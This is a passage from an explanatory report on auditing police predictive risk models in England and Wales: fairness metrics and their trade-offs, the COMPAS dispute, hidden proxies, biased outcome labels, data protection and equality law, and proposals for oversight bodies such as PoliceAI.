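This produces 2,000 decisions, about half of them with the model's grade. Both halves need a final grade because people sometimes change their minds when asked to think again.

The most useful cases are those in which the officer and the model disagree. With only two grades, one of them must be right. The results might look like this:

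| Model's grade | Disagreements | Officer switched to the model's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 150 | 60 (40%) |
| Wrong | 100 | 40 (40%) |

Here the model helped slightly, because officers corrected 60 mistakes and made 40 new ones, a net gain of 20 correct decisions. But they switched at the same rate whether the model was right or wrong, so they could not tell its good advice from its bad advice. If they had always followed the model, they would have gained 50 correct decisions. If they had switched in 60% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong, they would have gained 70.

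The auditor should subtract any improvement that came just from reconsidering the case, and count missed victims separately from false alarms. Trainers can also use these figures, for example to show officers the kinds of case in which the model tends to be wrong.

Officers may behave differently when a real person's safety depends on their grade, so the force should then run a live trial. It would calculate a score for every new case but show officers the scores for only a random half, keeping all existing protection in place. Officers who see scores in some cases may learn from them and change how they grade the rest. Randomly assigning whole teams to see scores or not would reduce this problem but require more cases.

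A live trial can detect a change in officers' decisions much sooner than a reduction in harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in follow-up visits from 50% to 60% of cases, a force would need about 400 cases in each half of the trial. To detect a fall in serious violence from 5% to 4%, it would need about 6,700 in each half. Most forces would have to pool cases with other forces or run the trial for years to reach that number. If officers make the same decisions with and without the score in the smaller test, there is little point in continuing to the larger one.

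## Testing for unequal errors between groups

A model can help officers overall and still make far more mistakes about one group than about another. To check for this, auditors calculate the usual error measures separately for each ethnic group, sex or age band and compare the results. A model can pass one of these comparisons and fail another on the same data, so auditors have to decide which errors matter most for the way police use the model.

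### What each test detects

Auditors commonly make four comparisons. The harm that a gap reveals depends on whether a flag leads to police attention or to help:

| Test | What a gap means if flags bring police attention | What a gap means if flags bring help |
|---|---|---|
| Equal precision | A flag is weaker evidence against people in one group | More of one group's help goes to people who did not need it |
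| Equal recall | Police overlook more of the offenders in one group | More of the people in danger in one group get no help |
| Equal false positive rates | Harmless people in one group get more police visits | Families in one group face more needless questions |
| Equal calibration | The same score overstates the danger from one group | The same score understates the danger to one group |

For punitive uses, the false positive rate matters most, because it measures how often people who were not going to offend are flagged. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows how a difference in this rate between groups can lead to unequal punishment. Suppose a police force makes 12 visits a year to each person it flags and none to anyone else. If the false positive rate is 15% in one group and 6.7% in another, people who were not going to offend get an average of 1.8 visits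 a year in the first group and 0.8 in the second.

Recall usually matters more for protective uses, because a victim the model misses loses more than a family that turns down an offer of support.

Calibration matters in both cases. Kent and colleagues point out that if a score of seven meant a higher risk for a man than for a woman, officers would have to correct for the difference themselves. They cite evidence that COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, overestimated the risk from women. Its developers worked mainly with data on men, who reoffend more often.

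### Why the tests conflict

When two groups have different base rates, a model generally cannot pass all the tests. In this invented example, it has the same precision and recall in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with the outcome | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) |
| Correct flags | 120 | 60 |
| False alarms | 120 | 60 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
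| False positive rate | 120 of 800 (15%) | 60 of 900 (6.7%) |

The model flags harmless people more than twice as often in group A. Chouldechova gives the identity behind this:

False positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × recall

The false positive rate is 0.25 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.15 for group A and 0.111 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.067 for group B. Because the groups have equal precision and recall but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

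A force could equalise the false positive rates, but only by accepting lower recall or precision. To cut group A's rate to 6.7% while keeping precision at 50%, the model could flag only about 107 people in that group, and recall would fall from 60% to 27%. To raise group B's rate to 15% with the same recall, it would have to wrongly flag 75 more people, and precision would fall to 31%. This second change would harm those 75 people without helping anyone in group A, so equal rates are not always an improvement.

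Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. They set three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people with the outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people without it. A model can meet all three only if its predictions are perfect or the two groups have equal base rates. It can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

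In a calibrated model, a group's average score equals its base rate. Suppose the base rate is 20% in group A and 10% in group B, and people with the outcome have an average score of 50% in both groups. In group A, these people are a fifth of the group, so they contribute 10 points to its average of 20%. The other four-fifths must contribute the remaining 10 points, so their average score must be 12.5%. In group B, the same calculation gives people without the outcome an average score of only 5.6%.

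This conflict explains much of a dispute about COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high score. The developer replied that high scores were about equally precise for both groups. Both were correct. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

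The different base rates explain only part of the gap. If precision and recall were equal across groups, the base rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was higher, mainly because the tool also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who did reoffend. An auditor can do the same calculation for any model to see how much of a gap the base rates explain.

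Chouldechova also compared defendants with similar ages, numbers of earlier offences and current charges. Among those who did not reoffend, the odds of a high score were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants, down from 2.6 times before the adjustment. A force that allowed precision to differ between groups by a few percentage points would have many more combinations of error rates to choose from than one that required exact equality.

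### The bias check app

Avon and Somerset Police says it does not use protected characteristics and that it checks its data so that bias "is not a factor in any output". In 2020 its business intelligence manager told The Bristol Cable that the modelling data excluded ethnicity and that the force had not noticed any ethnic bias. The force did not publish the reviews behind this statement.

The force later gave Wilding and Burgess a screenshot of a "bias check app". The app appeared to compare the average risk scores of white people and people of colour, and reported "no significant difference between the two". Eticas, the firm that reviewed the force's performance data, objected that monitoring ethnicity is "not equivalent to testing whether the model produces discriminatory outcomes". It said the lack of more detailed tests by ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status was a significant omission.

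Eticas is right, because averages can match when errors do not. Suppose a force flags everyone who scores 60 or above, and 100 of every 1,000 people offend in both groups:

| | 1,000 white people | 1,000 people of colour |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 900 people, each scoring 25 | 800 people, each scoring 20 |
| Flagged | 100 people, each scoring 75 | 200 people, each scoring 70 |
| Average score | 30 | 30 |
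| Correct flags | 50 | 60 |
| False alarms | 50 | 140 |
| Precision | 50% | 30% |
| Recall | 50% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 5.6% | 15.6% |

The app would show no difference here, although the model flags harmless people of colour nearly three times as often as harmless white people. The two groups have equal base rates, so base rates cannot explain the gap.

Equal average risk scores can be a bad sign. If two groups have different base rates, a calibrated model must give them different average scores. Equal averages would then mean that the same score stands for different levels of risk in the two groups.

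Comparing scores also doesn't show how likely people in each group are to have one. The Bristol Cable reported that police in the area were four times as likely to arrest a Black person as a white person. If, as a result, 40 of every 1,000 Black residents and 10 of every 1,000 white residents had a score, and both groups had the same average score, the app would pass the model despite this fourfold difference. An auditor should also report the number of people scored and flagged per 1,000 residents of each group.

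The force probably already has most of the data for a better test. Its app links scores to ethnicity, and its performance logs show how predictions compared with outcomes. If the force kept the individual predictions, an analyst could combine the two sources and calculate precision, recall and false positive rates for each ethnic group.

### The Ministry of Justice's fairness analysis

In the ministry's study of serious violence among people on probation, Setchi and colleagues left ethnicity out of their models and used it only to test them. They compared false positive rates for Asian, Black, Mixed, White and Other groups, and found that the rates were within the margins of error "once controlled for differences in prevalence and variable distributions".

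This finding is narrow because controlling for prevalence, or base rates, removes the gap that group A faced in the earlier example. Controlling for the variables can remove further differences. If police search Black people more often and so record more of their offences, a Black man and a white man with the same recorded history will still get the same score. The adjusted rates will match, but more harmless Black men will have a history that gets them flagged.

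The adjusted comparison is still useful because it suggests that the model treats people with similar records alike. But the researchers did not publish the unadjusted rates, the number of people in each ethnic group, or recall and calibration by ethnicity, so readers can't tell how much error rates actually differed between groups, or whether the margins were so wide that almost any result would have been within them.

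Setchi and colleagues found that a single model for everyone performed worst for women, so they built separate models for men and women. The results on the data used to build the models imply similar recall for both sexes and similar false positive rates, about 3.2% for men and 3.4% for women. The models would therefore pass a test of error rates, but a test of precision would show that a flag is less than half as likely to be right for a woman as for a man. If a flag led to stricter supervision, this lower precision would be a good reason to demand more evidence before acting on one for a woman.

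### Ethnicity in missing-person grades

Officers' own risk grades need the same tests. Black people made up 14% of missing people in England and Wales in 2019–20 but only 3% of the population. *Disproportion and Decision* (2025), a study funded by the Home Office, examined whether ethnicity affects how officers grade the risk to a missing person. It covers 18,266 people whom nine forces recorded as missing in 2021, counting only each person's first case.

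Officers graded white people high risk more often than people in any other ethnic group. Once the researchers adjusted for age, sex, recorded risks and other characteristics, ethnicity had no independent effect. But some of the characteristics that did affect the grade were more common in one ethnic group than another:

| Characteristic | Odds of a high grade rather than medium | Who had it more often |
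|---|---|---|
| Care order, which places a child in a council's care | Less than half | Black people, compared with white and Asian people |
| Recorded health risk, such as suicide or mental illness | 2.5 times as high | White people, compared with all other groups |
| Recorded risk of harm, such as domestic abuse | 1.2 times as high | White people, compared with all other groups |

Black missing people were also about five years younger on average, and younger people were slightly less likely to get a high grade.

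These differences are unfair if they lead officers to miss more of the Black people who come to harm. The study did not compare grades with later harm, so we can't tell from it whether this happens, but the result for care orders is worrying. Doyle and Barnes found that children in care in Devon and Cornwall came to recorded harm more often than other children. If the same is true elsewhere, officers who give children in care lower grades are making a mistake that affects Black children more often.

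The finding of no independent effect also depends on how well officers recorded the risks. The researchers suggest that some families may not mention mental illness because of stigma or distrust of the police, and that officers may not record it equally for everyone. Suppose 100 white people and 100 Black people are missing, and 40 in each group are suicidal. Officers record the danger for 30 of the suicidal white people and 15 of the suicidal Black people, and grade only those 45 as high risk. After adjustment for recorded risk, ethnicity has no effect on the grade, even though officers identified 75% of the suicidal white people and only 38% of the suicidal Black people.

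The data have serious gaps too. They exclude the Metropolitan Police, which handled 61% of Black missing-person cases in 2019–20, because it uses different software. The ethnicity field was incomplete or ambiguous in 43% of cases, mostly because officers had entered only "British". The researchers could fill some of these gaps from a separate field for ethnic appearance, but had to exclude many cases. They also could not account for differences between forces, which can be large. In one set of figures, Durham graded 2% of missing people as high risk and Surrey graded 36%.

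### How ethnicity and poverty enter a model

Leaving ethnicity out of a model does not remove its influence, because other variables, called proxies, can carry the same information. Postcode, income and education are common proxies. Avon and Somerset's violence model includes none of these, but it counts drug and weapons offences, which police often discover by searching people.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people in each of two ethnic groups carry drugs, but police search one group four times as often. They catch 40 people per 1,000 in that group and 10 in the other. A model that flags anyone with a recorded drug offence will flag four times as many people per 1,000 in the more heavily searched group, even if it has no variable for ethnicity.

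Setchi and colleagues looked for proxies by checking whether any single variable was strongly correlated with ethnicity. None was, and they concluded that there was little risk of the data revealing ethnicity. This check is too weak, because many weakly correlated variables can together predict ethnicity well. A better test is to train a second model to predict ethnicity from all the variables. An AUC near 0.5 would mean that the variables contain almost no information about ethnicity.

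A high AUC would not prove that the model is unfair, since the variables may also predict offending well. The auditor should refit the model without the suspect variables and compare its accuracy and gaps between groups with the original's. If removing drug offences narrows the gap in false positive rates and barely reduces accuracy, the force has no good reason to keep them in the model. This test requires ethnicity data, so a force that excludes ethnicity from its models should still keep the data for audits.

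A model that uses records of public services can indirectly factor in poverty. Bristol's model for child criminal exploitation used housing support, rent arrears and free school meals. Wilding and Burgess note that researchers at Cardiff University warned in 2018 that variables in the city's scoring work could be "proxies for poverty".

Councils know most about people who use their services. Two girls might both be missing school because the same man is grooming them. One lives in a council flat, gets free school meals and has a mother with rent arrears. The other's parents own their home and pay for a private counsellor. The council's records would hold several entries that could raise the first girl's risk score, but almost none for the second. A model built on these records would tend to produce more false alarms about poor families and miss more children from richer ones.

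Poverty may also make exploitation more likely, so dropping variables linked to poverty could make the model less accurate. An auditor can test this by comparing recall and false positive rates for children who do and don't get free school meals.

Limiting the data to police records doesn't solve the problem. After the switch to police data, Bristol staff found that some exploited girls were missing from the results. This suggests that the model may have had lower recall for girls than for boys, which would have made girls less likely to get help.

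### When equal measured errors hide unequal ones

All these tests compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so they can give the wrong answer if police record one group's outcomes more completely. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 domestic abuse victims in each of two groups. Every later attack in group A reaches the police, but only half of those in group B do:

| | Group A | Group B, as recorded | Group B, in reality |
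|---|---|---|---|
| Victims attacked again | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Missed victims | 50 | 50 | 140 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Recall | 50% | 50% | 30% |

The model appears perfectly fair, but it misses 70% of the victims in group B and 50% of those in group A.

*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) presents a way to test how much unrecorded offending could change a result. In its analysis of COMPAS, white defendants would have reoffended as often as Black defendants if another 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being arrested.

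The answer depends on whether those people had high or low scores. Using the published error rates, the researchers calculated that the true false positive rate for white defendants could be anywhere between about 4% and 29%, compared with the measured 23%. Precision could be anywhere from 59% to 94%. In most of the possible cases, the gaps between Black and white defendants were larger than in the recorded data. The tool would therefore not necessarily be fair even if both groups offended at the same rate.

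These calculations assume that police recorded every reoffence by Black defendants and made no false arrests. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are implausible, but made them to keep the explanation simple. Their method also shows only what could be true. An auditor can use it to find how much unrecorded offending would be needed to reverse a conclusion, then judge from victim surveys or hospital data whether that much is likely.

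Unequal policing distorts arrest data more for some crimes than for others. American surveys suggest that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, but police arrest Black people for drug offences at more than twice the rate. Limited evidence suggests that unequal policing affects arrests for violent crime much less. A fairness test that uses serious violence as the outcome is therefore more trustworthy than one that uses arrest for any offence, although it will have fewer cases.

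### Biased models and biased officers

Critics argue that better testing can't fix models trained on data from unequal policing. Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (2025) argues that police data reflect discriminatory practices such as stop and search, and that predictions then direct more policing at the same communities. It calls for the government to ban such systems. Hannah Couchman, then at the campaign group Liberty, told The Bristol Cable that algorithms relying on police data "will replicate this discrimination".

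Some police leaders now accept part of this criticism. The Guardian's *Police AI chief admits crime-fighting tech will have bias but vows to* (2026) reports that a senior officer admitted crime-fighting AI will contain bias and promised to combat the risks. Expecting some bias is more realistic than Avon and Somerset's aim of keeping it out of every output.

Kent and colleagues defend risk tools by arguing that police have to assess risk somehow, and that officers' unaided judgement is inconsistent, affected by prejudice and much harder to inspect. They cite an analysis of 31 studies in which risk tools were generally more accurate than unstructured judgement, and conclude that an imperfect tool is often better than none. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem also applies to human judgement, so replacing a model with officers would not avoid the conflict between fairness tests.

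The defenders are right that a tool should be compared with officers rather than with a perfect predictor. But higher average accuracy doesn't show that a tool is fairer, since all the improvement could be for one group. A force that defends its model this way should publish error rates by ethnic group for both the model and its officers, on the same cases. Avon and Somerset has published neither set of rates.

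The critics' case is strongest for models that use drug offences or arrests to decide whom police should visit. It is weaker for a model that uses victims' reports of serious violence to offer protection. Withdrawing that model could leave more victims without help. The force would still have to check that victims in every group are equally willing to report.

### Small groups and overlapping characteristics

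The groups with the most reason for concern are often the hardest to test. Before looking at results, the auditor should list the groups, the measures and the largest gap the force will accept. People whose ethnicity is not recorded should be a separate group, because the model's errors may differ for them.

The next step is to count the outcomes in each group as well as the people, and to report a margin of error for each group's results. A result of "no significant difference" may mean only that the group was too small for the test to detect one.

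Merging groups gives larger samples but can hide differences in their error rates. Suppose the false positive rate is 5% for 900 harmless Asian people and 20% for 100 harmless Black people. The combined rate for "people of colour" is 6.5%. If the rate for white people is also 6.5%, the model seems fair, although it flags harmless Black people about three times as often as harmless white people.

It is better to combine several years of data, or data from several forces, as Setchi and colleagues recommend. The auditor should also check each force separately, in case a gap between groups in one force disappears in the combined figures.

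Characteristics can also combine in ways that separate tests miss. In this invented example, 100 missing people in each of four groups come to harm, and the table gives the number whom officers had graded high risk:

| | Female | Male | Recall for both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| Black | 40 | 60 | 50% |
| Recall for both ethnic groups | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Testing by ethnicity alone or by sex alone would find equal recall. Only the combined table shows that officers miss 60% of the Black women and white men who come to harm, compared with 40% of the others.

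An auditor can't reliably test every combination of characteristics. Five ethnic groups, two sexes and three age bands make 30 combinations, and even a completely fair model would probably show a gap in some of them by chance. The auditor should choose a few combinations in advance, such as Black children in care, based on earlier evidence, and check whether any surprising gap also appears in new data.

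Statistical models can improve estimates for small groups by drawing them towards the overall average. This reduces the effect of chance, but it can also make a real gap look smaller, so the auditor should publish the raw counts as well.

Some groups are too small for any of these methods. The missing-person study left 62 transgender people out of its regressions because there were too few to analyse. An auditor could still read all 62 files, check whether officers had overlooked any obvious danger, and ask the officers and families involved what was missing from the form.

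## Deciding who answers for a model and when to withdraw it

If an audit finds that a model misses too many victims or makes far more mistakes about one group than about others, the chief constable has to decide what to do about it in England and Wales. A government factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), makes chief officers responsible for when and how their forces use AI. They answer to elected police and crime commissioners until the government abolishes and replaces those posts.

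No law deals specifically with predictive models. Chief officers have to apply general laws on data protection, equality and human rights, none of which sets a minimum accuracy.

### What the law requires of a force

Part 3 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* covers the personal data that police use for law enforcement. The data must be accurate, relevant and not excessive, and the force may keep them no longer than necessary. As far as possible, the force must also separate facts from opinions, and suspects from convicted people, victims and witnesses. A model that counts every offence linked to a person, whether or not detectives later eliminated that person, sits uneasily with this. (If police have no crime in mind, as in many missing-person cases, the similar rules of the UK GDPR may apply instead.)

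A force must complete a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. If the risk would stay high despite the planned safeguards, the force must consult the ICO, the data protection regulator, before starting. The Act does not require the force to publish the assessment or include error rates in it. If the force only promises that "an officer will review the score", the assessment is of little use, because it lacks any estimate of how many people the model will wrongly flag or what will happen to them.

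A policy can be lawful even if the police force's own assessment admits a high risk. The legal news site Local Government Lawyer reported that a judge in July 2026 upheld the Metropolitan Police's decision to keep certain data for 90 days, although the force's assessment assumed that the remaining risks were high.

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires a force to consider how its policies affect people of different races, sexes, ages and other protected groups. The leading case on police algorithms is Bridges, in which the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. The court found three faults:

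- The force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where to use the cameras.
- Its impact assessment wrongly assumed that the cameras did not interfere with the right to private life.
- It had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex.

The force breached the equality duty by failing to find out whether the software was biased, even though there was no clear evidence that it was. The supplier's wish to keep its training data secret did not excuse that failure. The same reasoning should apply to a risk model, whether a supplier or the force's own staff built it. A force that has compared only average scores between ethnic groups, and not errors, would struggle to show that it had checked properly.

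In April 2026 the Metropolitan Police defeated both grounds of a challenge to its facial recognition policy, so *Bridges* does not mean that courts will usually rule against the police. In its judgment, *R (Thompson and Carlo)* (2026), the Divisional Court stressed that it was not judging the merits of the technology. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, notes that the narrow challenge left significant questions open. Discrimination was one of them, according to *The Data Brief*, a bulletin from 5 Essex Chambers, the chambers of one of the force's barristers. The claimants have said they will appeal.

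A closer precedent for risk scoring is the Gangs Violence Matrix, the Metropolitan Police's scored list of suspected gang members. The force conceded in a 2022 settlement that it had operated the list unlawfully. But a settlement doesn't bind other forces, so it is still unclear how a court would treat a model like Avon and Somerset's.

### When "a human decides"

Avon and Somerset Police say that an officer finalises every decision. If the officer is meaningfully involved in the decision, the special rules on automated decisions do not apply. Those rules became weaker on 5 February 2026, when changes made by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came fully into force.

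Under the new section 50A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. It is significant if it has an adverse legal effect on someone, or a similarly serious adverse effect. Previously, police could not take significant, solely automated decisions unless the law required or authorised them. That ban now covers only decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, and it also has an exception for people who give explicit consent.

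For other significant automated decisions, the force must tell the person about the decision, consider what they say, and let them contest it and have a human intervene. It can skip these steps if they would prejudice the prevention of crime, among other reasons, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. A person could therefore be subject to an automated decision and its review without being told of either.

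The Avon and Somerset violence model uses only counts of past offences, so the remaining ban probably wouldn't apply to it even if nobody checked its scores. The ban would apply to a model that used mental health records.

The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone judging it must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can add detail through regulations that Parliament must approve. The ICO says it has consulted on a draft explanation of the rules (*The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)*, 2025, updated June 2026).

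An officer is meaningfully involved in a decision if they read the crime reports behind a score and are free to reject it, but probably not if they approve 200 names in an hour. An auditor can check how long officers spend on each case, which other records they open and how often they disagree with the score, though a high rate of agreement proves little on its own, as with Spain's VioGén system.

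It is harder to tell whether a decision is solely automated when a model produces a ranked list. Suppose a model ranks 1,000 domestic abuse victims, and an officer reads the files of the top 30 and chooses 15 for extra protection. The woman ranked 31st loses her chance of that protection without anyone looking at her case. If that is a significant adverse effect, her exclusion is arguably a solely automated decision. The force could reduce the problem by having officers also read a random sample of files from below the cut-off.

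In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to give someone a contract. The ruling does not bind British courts and did not concern policing, but its reasoning would cover a police score that officers almost always follow.

Genuine human involvement takes a model outside the rules on automated decisions, but the duties on accuracy, impact assessment, equality and private life still apply. In Bridges, officers checked the computer's matches before acting on them, but the court held that this did not satisfy the equality duty.

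### The EU's ban on some predictions

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality traits. "Solely" refers to what the prediction is based on, so an officer's approval would not by itself make it lawful.

The ban exempts AI that helps a human assess someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Software could therefore help a detective compare suspects whom CCTV and phone records already connect to a robbery, but it could not use residents' ages, addresses and family histories to predict who will commit one. The ban does not cover predictions about victims or most forecasts about places, because they do not assess an individual's risk of offending.

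Avon and Somerset's violence model would be a borderline case. Its 91 variables are counts of recorded offences, which a defender could call verifiable facts. A critic could reply that the counts are not evidence of involvement in any particular crime, and that combining them into a score is profiling. EU lawmakers evidently expected some reoffending models to remain legal, because the Act lists predictions of reoffending that are not based solely on profiling as "high-risk" instead of banning them. Models that predict who will become a victim of crime are also high-risk.

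The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, suitable data, event logs, human oversight and tested accuracy. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses like these, so older guidance that gives the 2026 date is unreliable. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make existing systems comply.

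The Act does not bind British police, so a British force could lawfully use a model that the EU bans, as long as the force met its general duties.

### Voluntary safeguards

British police have several voluntary frameworks, but these can achieve little when nobody enforces them, as Avon and Somerset's experience shows. The force says that all its models follow ALGO-CARE, a checklist from work on Durham's custody tool. Under it, a police algorithm should be advisory, lawful, granular, challengeable, accurate, responsible and explainable, and have a clear owner. The checklist includes a question about whether a force can justify its rate of false positives, for example, but sets no limit on that rate.

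The force's models probably did not all meet this standard. Reviewers could not find the code or variables for the Bristol exploitation models, and staff could not explain the scores. John Pegram needed solicitors to confirm that he was in the Offender Management App, so he had little chance of challenging what it held. A force can complete a checklist honestly at the start and still fall short later, so someone needs to repeat the check.

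The force also cites the National Police Chiefs' Council's covenant, which sets out broad principles such as lawfulness and transparency, and its playbook on governance and deployment. The College of Policing's *Deciding when to use AI* is more practical. It advises each force to keep a central register of its AI, though a force that ignores this advice faces no automatic penalty.

Guidance can still affect a court's decision. In September 2026 a judge ordered Warwickshire Police to delete a record partly because the force had misapplied College guidance on how long to keep it. Administrative Court Blog's *The limits of police record retention* (2026) explains that the force had treated ten years as a minimum, when it was only the point when a review was due. A promise to be "responsible" would be much harder to enforce than this guidance, which gave staff specific criteria to apply.

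Ethics committees can ask questions that a checklist does not, provided that they meet. The contrast between the two forces is stark:

| | West Midlands committee | Avon and Somerset data science group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Academics, lay members and people from policing | People with "relevant business experience" |
| Meetings | At least quarterly since 2019 | None by June 2026 |
| Published papers | Most papers and minutes | No meetings to record |
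| Role | Advises on projects, from first ideas to tools ready for use | Decides whether to refer a project to the main ethics committee |

Oswald and colleagues interviewed 26 people and studied the West Midlands committee's papers. They concluded that such a committee can improve police AI only if it has a clear role, the chief constable's support and genuine community representation. Oswald chairs the committee, so this is partly an insider's study, but it is frank about the committee's weak position. The committee has no budget or powers of its own, and the commissioner's office provides its secretariat.

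Regular meetings allowed the committee to vote against the national violence model after a coding error came to light. West Midlands also commissioned an independent evaluation of its offender model while two offender management units were testing it. The resulting *RFSDi IOM Evaluation Report* (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2023) examined how staff used the model and whether it helped them manage risk, but not whether it reduced crime.

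In Avon and Somerset, the group that never met was meant to advise the force and give it a point at which to pause a project, so the force lost both safeguards. A force can avoid this by sending every new model to its committee, whether or not the developers see an ethical problem, and by requiring the chief constable to give written reasons for rejecting the committee's advice.

Other forces are trying similar arrangements. Elworthy (2026), in *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI*, reported in November that independent experts would examine Cambridgeshire police's AI. The panel will be more useful if it sees error rates as well as descriptions of the tools.

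### What John Pegram could find out

Pegram first heard of the Offender Management App in 2023 and suspected he was on it. The police confirmed this in 2024 but would not elaborate. In 2025 they told him that he had a profile but no score.

In July 2025 his lawyers told the force he intended to bring a legal challenge. He wants the force to remove his details and scrap the app. Wilding and Burgess reported in June 2026 that he still did not know what other data the force held or how it might affect the way officers treated him. The force would not comment on his case.

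The right he relied on is in section 45 of the Data Protection Act, which lets people ask police for their personal data. Bristol Copwatch, the group that Pegram leads, has published a template with Liberty's help. Bristol Copwatch's *What is a data subject access request?* suggests naming the app and asking for:

- the risk score and the data behind it
- anything that the force recorded or shared because of the score
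- correspondence about the person's inclusion
- the logic of any automated decision

The last request goes further than section 45, which covers the data, their source and their recipients, but not how a model works. A person has a clearer right to information about a decision if it was significant and solely automated. So a force that says an officer makes every decision also limits what it has to explain.

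The police normally have a month to reply. The ICO says the 2025 Act lets them take longer over complex requests and requires only reasonable searches. They can withhold information if releasing it would harm the prevention or detection of crime. The person can ask the ICO to check whether the refusal was lawful, or go to court. Police must now also make it easier to complain about their use of personal data and acknowledge complaints within 30 days.

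Someone who does obtain a score may find it hard to correct. If the model gave Pegram 70 out of 100, a record of "70" is accurate even if the prediction was poor. It is usually easier to challenge the information behind the score, such as an offence that police linked to the wrong man. A person can ask the force to correct inaccurate data and erase data it holds unlawfully.

In the Warwickshire case, a judge ordered the police to permanently delete such data. They had kept an allegation that an autistic boy, at the age of eight, had stamped on a stable worker's foot and made threats, although he was too young to be criminally responsible. The judge found that keeping the record breached his right to private life and discriminated against him because of his disability. The order came almost two years after his mother's solicitor first asked for the deletion.

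The High Court had reached a similar result in 2020 over data the Metropolitan Police had kept on a child since he was 11, as Local Government Lawyer's *Court finds retention of data obtained under Prevent Strategy* reports. But the judge in that case found no breach of the equality duty.

Both cases concerned records, not predictions. Deleting a record should remove it from a person's future scores, but it will not automatically change a score already saved in a report or sent to another agency. People also can't ask about a record unless they know or suspect that police hold one, and most of the people on the Offender Management App have no particular reason to ask.

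### PoliceAI and the case for a regulator

The government created PoliceAI, a national centre hosted by the College of Policing, to address uneven practice between forces. Accounts of its start date differ because it began in stages. The government announced it in January 2026, setup began in April, and it formally launched on 10 June (Science & Technology in Policing, *Launch of PoliceAI*, 2026).

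PoliceAI has a budget of £75 million over three years, according to its official launch notice, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*. Some announcements in January said £115 million, but the government's factsheet shows that this sum also pays for other police technology.

PoliceAI will test tools, fund forces that adopt them and publish a national register, with a first version due by autumn 2026. It has no power to ban a model. The factsheet states that PoliceAI will not make ethical judgements on whether forces should use a tool, and that chief officers will continue to decide this.

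Its first-year work is mostly about other kinds of AI. It plans to trial tools that sort and summarise digital evidence in up to ten forces, and to work on deepfakes and stolen goods. Wilding and Burgess report that the College's head, Andy Marsh, said in an interview that the College was examining about 100 tools already in use, including some for predictive policing. Marsh, who was previously Avon and Somerset's chief constable, wants to find the tools that work and "spread them like wildfire through policing".

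In *Policing minister on the launch of PoliceAI*, Jones argued that it would be pointless for every force to check the same models for accuracy and bias. That argument works well for translation software, which does much the same job in every force, but less well for risk models, whose accuracy depends on local recording habits and base rates. PoliceAI could supply the test method and an independent analyst, but each force would still need results from its own cases.

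Jones also said that AI "will never have a zero-error rate" and that all forces would have to complete the register. The factsheet is less firm, saying that the government "expects" chief constables to complete the register and will act if they don't. It also says that the contents should follow the exemptions in freedom of information law. *England and Wales*, an article by the civil liberties group Statewatch, concludes that the register may be neither complete nor compulsory. A register that omitted error rates and withdrawn models would also be of little help to an auditor.

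Liberty's *Predictive policing* calls for much stronger controls. The campaign group wants:

- full openness about police use of AI
- binding limits on the data that police feed into it
- independent testing before and during use, with a ban on unsafe or discriminatory systems
- a named person accountable for every decision that AI assists
- training for every officer who uses it
- a traceable record of how each decision came about
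- a right for those affected to be told and to challenge the decision
- an independent regulator to enforce all of this

Most of these demands match faults that audits have already found. The demand to tell everyone affected is the hardest to accept without exceptions, because telling a violent man could reveal that his partner has spoken to the police. The force could delay telling him, record why, and have someone independent review the delay.

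On one page, Liberty asks the government to make PoliceAI the regulator, but in its petition, *Demand Limits on Police AI*, it asks only for an independent regulator. A body separate from PoliceAI would be better. PoliceAI's job is to help forces adopt AI quickly, and its director answers to the College, so it would have a reason to be lenient with tools it had promoted.

Academics have also asked for more than the government has promised. In June 2026 the Probable Futures project published 26 recommendations, including independent national evaluation and mandatory transparency, according to Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing*. Parliament may return to the subject soon. On 25 November 2026 the Home Affairs Committee announced an inquiry into what governance would keep police technology proportionate and maintain public confidence, with evidence due by 3 February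 2027 (*New inquiry*, 2026).

### Setting the conditions in advance

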